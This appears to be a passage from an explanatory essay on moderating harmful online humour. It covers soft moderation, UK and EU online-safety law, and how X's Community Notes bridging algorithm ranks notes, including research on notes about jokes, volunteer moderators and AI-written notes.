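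Facebook, whose rules came out best, also funded the research through a competitive grant to Matamoros-Fernández and Amy Johnson, which the article discloses. Facebook's *Content Governance request for proposals* set awards at $50,000 to $100,000, paid to the researcher's institution as an unrestricted gift. The authors declared no competing interests. They quoted the rules at length, so readers can check the comparison, and they criticised Facebook for leaving satire undefined. The grant is a reason to read the comparison carefully, but there is no sign that it changed the result.

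The article proposes remedies beyond deleting posts. A platform could add a label or warning, recommend the joke less often, or switch off likes and sharing. It could also publish educational material about humour and harm, as some platforms did about Covid-19 misinformation. In the bus example, TikTok could leave the man's video up but stop recommending it.

Soft moderation, which leaves a post up but labels it or limits its reach, makes wrong decisions less harmful but harder to notice. Creators may not notice that a video has stopped spreading, though they would notice if it were removed. The authors acknowledge that soft moderation is difficult to audit and needs its own forms of accountability.

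### How British and European law treat lawful harm

Early drafts of Britain's Online Safety Bill would have made the largest platforms assess the risks that "legal but harmful" content posed to adults and explain how they would deal with it. The government dropped those provisions in November 2022, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2022) announced in *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*. In *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, the minister responsible, Donelan (2022), argued that it wasn't "morally right to censor speech online that is legal to say in person".

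Donelan's worry was reasonable, because companies facing a vague legal duty may remove anything doubtful, and ambiguity makes jokes especially vulnerable. But the abandoned duties required platforms to assess risks and explain their policies, not to remove every harmful joke. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues add that platforms already restrict much lawful speech under their own rules, often inconsistently. Some legal pressure to explain those decisions could therefore help speakers as well as the people they joke about.

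The humour article quotes a passage from Bartolo and Matamoros-Fernández's 2023 essay *Online Harms* in which they ask whether legal ideas of harm are always the best way to debate online harms, and "when legal frameworks might reach their limits". Jokes that harm by repetition are a plausible example of such a limit, since thousands of people may each contribute a little without any of them doing something the law should punish.

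The government replaced the dropped provisions with what it called a "triple shield". Carnegie UK explains that platforms would have to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms consistently and give adults tools to avoid certain lawful content. It objected that ministers had not justified removing the duty to assess lawful harm to adults. Brookings' *U.K. government purges “legal but harmful” provisions* pointed out that the new version still singled out some legal speech, including hate speech, for special treatment.

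The Online Safety Act 2023 keeps that treatment. Ofcom's *Draft user empowerment assessment guidance* lists abuse that targets race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment among the content that adults must be able to control. The duty applies to the UK's largest and most widely used services, which have obligations beyond the Act's baseline rules (LexBlog, *UK Online Safety Update*, 2026). A racist parody could be covered, but someone would first have to decide that it was abusive and not merely a joke.

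These controls are not yet in force. In July 2026, Ofcom named the services with the extra duties, and it consulted until October on how they should comply. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* (2026) reports that the final codes are due by mid-2027 and that the user-control duties won't apply before the relevant codes are ready.

Even then, the controls will deal with only part of the harm the humour article describes. A British Chinese user could hide yellow-peril memes from her own feed, but her neighbours and colleagues would still see them, and the memes could still damage her standing with those people. The article also objects that such tools make people who face abuse responsible for protecting themselves.

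*How do we understand online harms?* (*Journal of Media Law*, 2024) describes Britain's idea of harm as narrow, limited to physical and psychological injury to individuals. The EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It requires platforms that reach about a tenth of the EU's population to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to non-discrimination and freedom of expression, and to undergo independent audits. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, published an analysis arguing that this approach recognises harm from a platform's design as well as from individual posts.

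The EU approach suits the problem of repeated jokes better. A risk assessment could examine whether "Use This Sound" helps racist parodies spread, without anyone ruling on each video. Still, the Act does not specifically require platforms to assess humour. According to the 2023 article, the Act's examples of lawful harm concerned health, security, elections and disinformation, and the authors saw only an opportunity to include demeaning jokes. They wanted regulators and platforms to consult the people most affected rather than decide alone which harms count.

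## Community Notes: what a consensus algorithm leaves out

X, formerly Twitter, relies on volunteers to correct misleading posts through Community Notes. They write short notes that add context, and an algorithm selects which ones the public sees below the post. This is a form of soft moderation, because the post stays up. Twitter began a US pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, renamed it Community Notes in November 2022 and extended it worldwide over the next two years.

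### How a note gets onto a post

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), published in *Science Advances* in 2026, describes how Community Notes works. Contributors sign up and rate other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can write notes once at least five of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual outcomes. Other users with a verified phone number can request a note on a post.

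If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could always get its way. It uses a bridging algorithm instead, a scoring method that favours notes with good ratings from people who usually disagree. The algorithm has no record of anyone's politics. It gives each rater and each note a viewpoint, which is a number above or below zero, and adjusts these numbers until they predict the actual ratings as closely as possible. In simple form:

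predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The notes with the highest general helpfulness go public.

In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.5, every rater has a leniency of 0, and a note needs a general helpfulness of at least 0.4. Ten people rate two notes. Nine have a viewpoint of +1 and one has a viewpoint of −1.

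| Note | Ratings from the nine | Rating from the tenth | General helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | Hidden |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Public |

Viewpoint alone explains every rating of note A. The predicted rating is 0.5 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for the nine raters who liked it and 0.5 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for the tenth. The note's general helpfulness therefore stays at 0, and X hides it even though 90% of raters liked it. Only general helpfulness can explain the ratings of note B, because any viewpoint value that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other.

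If only the nine had rated note A, either number could explain their ratings. But *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses X's published settings, which penalise large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. Under these settings, the note's general helpfulness would be about 0.08, and the note would still need support from the other side. The real system adds further models and checks but works on the same principle.

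Most notes do not get the support they need to be displayed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti calculated that by March 2025, X had displayed 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters had agreed that 2.81% were unhelpful, and the other 85.22% had no verdict.

### What volunteers did with jokes

In *The importance of centering harm in data infrastructures for 'soft moderation'*, a 2025 article in *New Media & Society*, Matamoros-Fernández and Nadia Jude studied how this system handles humour. *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* (Jude and Matamoros-Fernández, 2025), written for a wider audience on the website Tech Policy Press, describes their close reading of public notes whose writers had classified the post as satirical. The researchers chose humour because its ambiguity is a known problem for moderators, and because satire is often untrue on purpose.

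They also examined the form that contributors fill in. Contributors first mark whether the post is misleading, and can then tick optional reasons, such as a factual error or a joke that people might take for fact. The form used to include optional questions about how many people would believe the post and whether it could do "considerable harm" or "little harm", but X removed them in 2024.

The volunteers mostly sorted posts into true or false, real or fake. One post used an edited screenshot to claim that Elon Musk, X's owner, had changed the colour of the like button, a running joke on the site. Volunteers wrote four notes on it, one of which went public. Some of the other jokes they corrected criticised people in power, while others relied on racist or sexist stereotypes. In both cases, the volunteers addressed the false detail and ignored the joke's message. Even those who had filled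 in the harm field didn't discuss harm in their notes.

The Tech Policy Press article gives examples but no counts, so it can't show how common any of this was. It doesn't name ADM+S as a funder.

The bridging algorithm may itself discourage volunteers from mentioning harm. For example, a doctored photo might show a politician in an apron, with an invented quotation about leaving the economy to her husband. Raters on both sides could accept a note saying that the photo is edited and she never said it. If the note added that the joke demeans women, some would probably no longer rate it helpful, and X might never display it. Contributors who want their notes to appear therefore have a reason to mention only what was faked.

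Jude and Matamoros-Fernández suspected that harmless fakes were especially likely to get public notes, since people easily agree that they are fake. Later figures don't clearly support this. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 6.6% of human-written notes about satire and jokes went public, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes overall. However, the study identified topics by searching for words in the notes, so the satire and jokes category may include notes arguing that a post needs no correction because it is a joke. X never displays notes of that kind, so the 6.6% may understate how often corrections of jokes succeed.

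### How well notes correct falsehoods

The notes that appear are often accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites research in which medical professionals checked 205 notes about Covid-19 and judged 98% accurate.

Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023. Volunteers had proposed notes for all of them, but X displayed notes on only 6,753. The researchers estimated how each of those would have spread without a note by combining the histories of similar posts that had no public note. In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 45.7% fewer reposts and 14.0% fewer views than expected.

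By the time notes appeared, many people had already seen the posts. Notes reduced reposts by 11.4% and views by 5.7%, measured from the moment of posting. Those that appeared within 12 hours cut total reposts by about a quarter, while those that took more than 47 hours made almost no difference. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an average wait of just over 24 hours. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median of about 15 hours in early 2025, which is lower partly because a few very late notes raise an average.

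The reduction in reposts was among the largest where the note's writer had flagged altered media or misleading satire. This makes the corrected jokes more of a concern, because a note on political satire may also shrink its audience. For demeaning jokes, the small fall in views probably matters more. If the harm comes from repeatedly seeing the same stereotype, as Matamoros-Fernández has argued, a note that mainly stops people from reposting it prevents only part of that harm.

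Posts on divisive subjects are less likely to get a public note. Around the 2024 US election, 6.9% of election-related notes went public, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller gaps in the same direction for elections in Britain, France and Germany. By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation went public. The researchers didn't check the accuracy of the hidden election notes, some of which presumably should stay hidden.

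NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, examined false claims about the November 2026 midterm elections and found that X's Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

### Who has to agree

The algorithm measures disagreement on a single scale, which in the United States corresponds closely to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos added a second scale to its basic model and refitted it to 212.9 million ratings, which improved its predictions. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings on which left and right raters hardly disagreed, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided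 them most.

Some of these notes may be less helpful, so publishing more of them wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. But the result shows how much publication depends on which disagreements the algorithm can represent. Neither scale records race or gender. Two people who disagree about taxes and vaccines may both be white and see nothing wrong with a joke about Chinese people eating bats. Matamoros-Fernández's work on humour emphasises who is joking about whom, and the algorithm has no information about either.

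X doesn't publish contributors' demographics, so outsiders can't tell how many belong to the groups such jokes target. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of contributors casts a disproportionate share of the ratings and is much more politically polarised than other contributors.

Language also limits who takes part. Andreou and Sirivianos counted only 1,921 notes in Greek script out of 2.33 million. X published 7.76% of these, compared with 10.85% of all notes, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how few ratings Greek notes received. The far more numerous Portuguese, French and Turkish notes did better than average. Of the ten language groups in the study, only Hindi remained below average after the adjustment. It had just 2,540 notes, although hundreds of millions of people speak it. The researchers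 identified languages by their scripts and accent marks, so they would have missed Hindi written in Latin letters.

### Is harm a fair test?

X built Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. By that standard, a note identifying the photo of the politician as fake succeeds, even if it ignores the sexism. A professional fact-checker might write the same note. Jude and Matamoros-Fernández acknowledge that critics often fault fact-checking in general for overlooking harm. It would be unfair to treat a note's failure to condemn stereotypes as a failure to correct falsehoods.

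Harm still matters in choosing which falsehoods to correct. Nobody can check everything, so professional fact-checkers learn to prioritize claims that could do damage. Volunteers spent time on the like button that they could have spent on something more serious. X's form once included an optional question about harm. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, also mentioned the loss of that question in its submission to Meta's Oversight Board, though fact-checkers have an interest in how this debate turns out.

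It is also fair to judge companies on harm when they use notes in place of other moderation. In 2023, X described Community Notes as the focus of its approach to disinformation, then cut its moderation team and left the European Union's code of practice on the subject. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the United States. In the same announcement, it relaxed its rules on hate speech and promised a more personalised approach to political content. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports that Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm and launched its version that April.

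Jude and Matamoros-Fernández objected to the combination of these changes. They argued that notes were a poor substitute for moderators who understand the local culture, especially when marginalised people were losing other protections. They also predicted that Meta's notes would probably reflect the politics of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and favour the political right.

The first argument is stronger than the second. Notes can't make up for weaker rules on hate speech, although those rules would have left people less protected even if Meta had kept its fact-checkers. The evidence from X, if anything, suggests the opposite of the predicted political bias. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at US posts for which someone had proposed a note. Notes went public on 12.9% of posts by right-leaning users and 8.3% by left-leaning users, though differences in who deletes their posts may partly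 explain the gap. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes also reduced later reposts more for right-leaning posts, by 55.0% against 42.6%. Neither study covers Meta, whose system didn't yet exist when Jude and Matamoros-Fernández made their prediction.

They prefer moderation by experts, AI and crowd workers with knowledge of the place and time. They see promise in Wikipedia, where volunteers have a say in the rules, and in governments' use of bridging algorithms to find consensus on limited policy questions. They add that such systems have had trouble respecting marginalised views or haven't been tested on this. Beyond moderation, they suggest media reform, measures to shape markets, and broad civil society coalitions led by the "Global Majority" (people of African, Asian, Latin American and Indigenous descent). The article only lists these ideas, so it is hard to judge how they would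 work or what they would cost.

### What volunteers can do, and what it costs them

Volunteers sometimes take harm into account. *Community-led moderation in ‘the ruins’ of Twitter/X* (Kasianenko, Matamoros-Fernández and Boichak, 2025) studies the North Atlantic Fella Organization (NAFO), an online group that has mocked and debunked Russian propaganda since May 2022. The researchers interviewed 24 members and analysed 189 community notes containing the word "NAFO". They also collected over four million tweets that mentioned the group, and closely read 64 that discussed Community Notes.

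Members encouraged one another to join Community Notes and to write and rate notes about the war. They sometimes used notes to ridicule pro-Russian accounts that had criticised NAFO. This differs from neutral fact-checking, and a bridging algorithm should resist this kind of organised effort if people outside the group also rate the notes.

Other members preferred a tactic they called "bonking". They posted memes under a false claim to ridicule it and provoke its author into breaking X's rules, then reported the author. Someone who saw only the memes might think NAFO was the abusive side, and provoking people into breaking rules is a questionable way to enforce them.

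Members who disliked this approach searched for ethnic slurs and common propaganda themes and reported what they found. They were looking for harm, which suggests that the true-or-false approach in Community Notes comes partly from the questions on X's form. The work was distressing, and X's response made it worse. One member described an account that made threats of rape or murder and kept returning within hours of being reported or removed. Members settled quarrels, verified newcomers and fundraisers, and checked on colleagues who were wearing themselves out.

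Kasianenko and colleagues conclude that volunteers can fill gaps in platform governance, but only with a lot of time and emotional effort. The study didn't measure whether NAFO reduced the spread of propaganda. NAFO's members were unusually committed because of the war, so other platforms probably can't count on volunteers to work as hard against everyday racist jokes.

### AI writers and the newer systems

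AI accounts now write many of X's Community Notes, which human contributors then rate. They have done so since September 2025. R Street Institute found that 24 of these accounts had written 31,464 notes by March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, about twice the rate for notes written by humans. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a later report that eight bots were writing half of X's notes. In October 2026, DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

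X's team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) argues in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* that AI adds to what humans write, and that human raters still decide which notes appear. An AI writer must pass checks before it can take part, and it can submit more notes if its earlier ones did well.

This could strengthen the tendencies that Jude and Matamoros-Fernández criticised. Rewarding writers for successful notes favours corrections that both sides accept easily. AI writers can submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, so they can't argue that a harmless joke should be left alone. Their notes about satire and jokes went public 25.9% of the time, against 6.6% for human notes, and raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. But R Street Institute didn't separate harmless jokes from harmful ones. To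 find out whether AI makes the problem worse, someone would have to repeat the 2025 study with AI-written notes.

Such a study is possible because X publishes its algorithm, notes and ratings. It would be much harder on Facebook or TikTok, which has a similar system called Footnotes. A submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) pointed out that neither Meta nor TikTok had published the algorithm behind its program. Meta says its notes program is now bigger than fact-checking, but Indicator says this is "not the whole story". Although Meta started from X's code, outsiders can't confirm what it runs now or who has to agree before a note appears.
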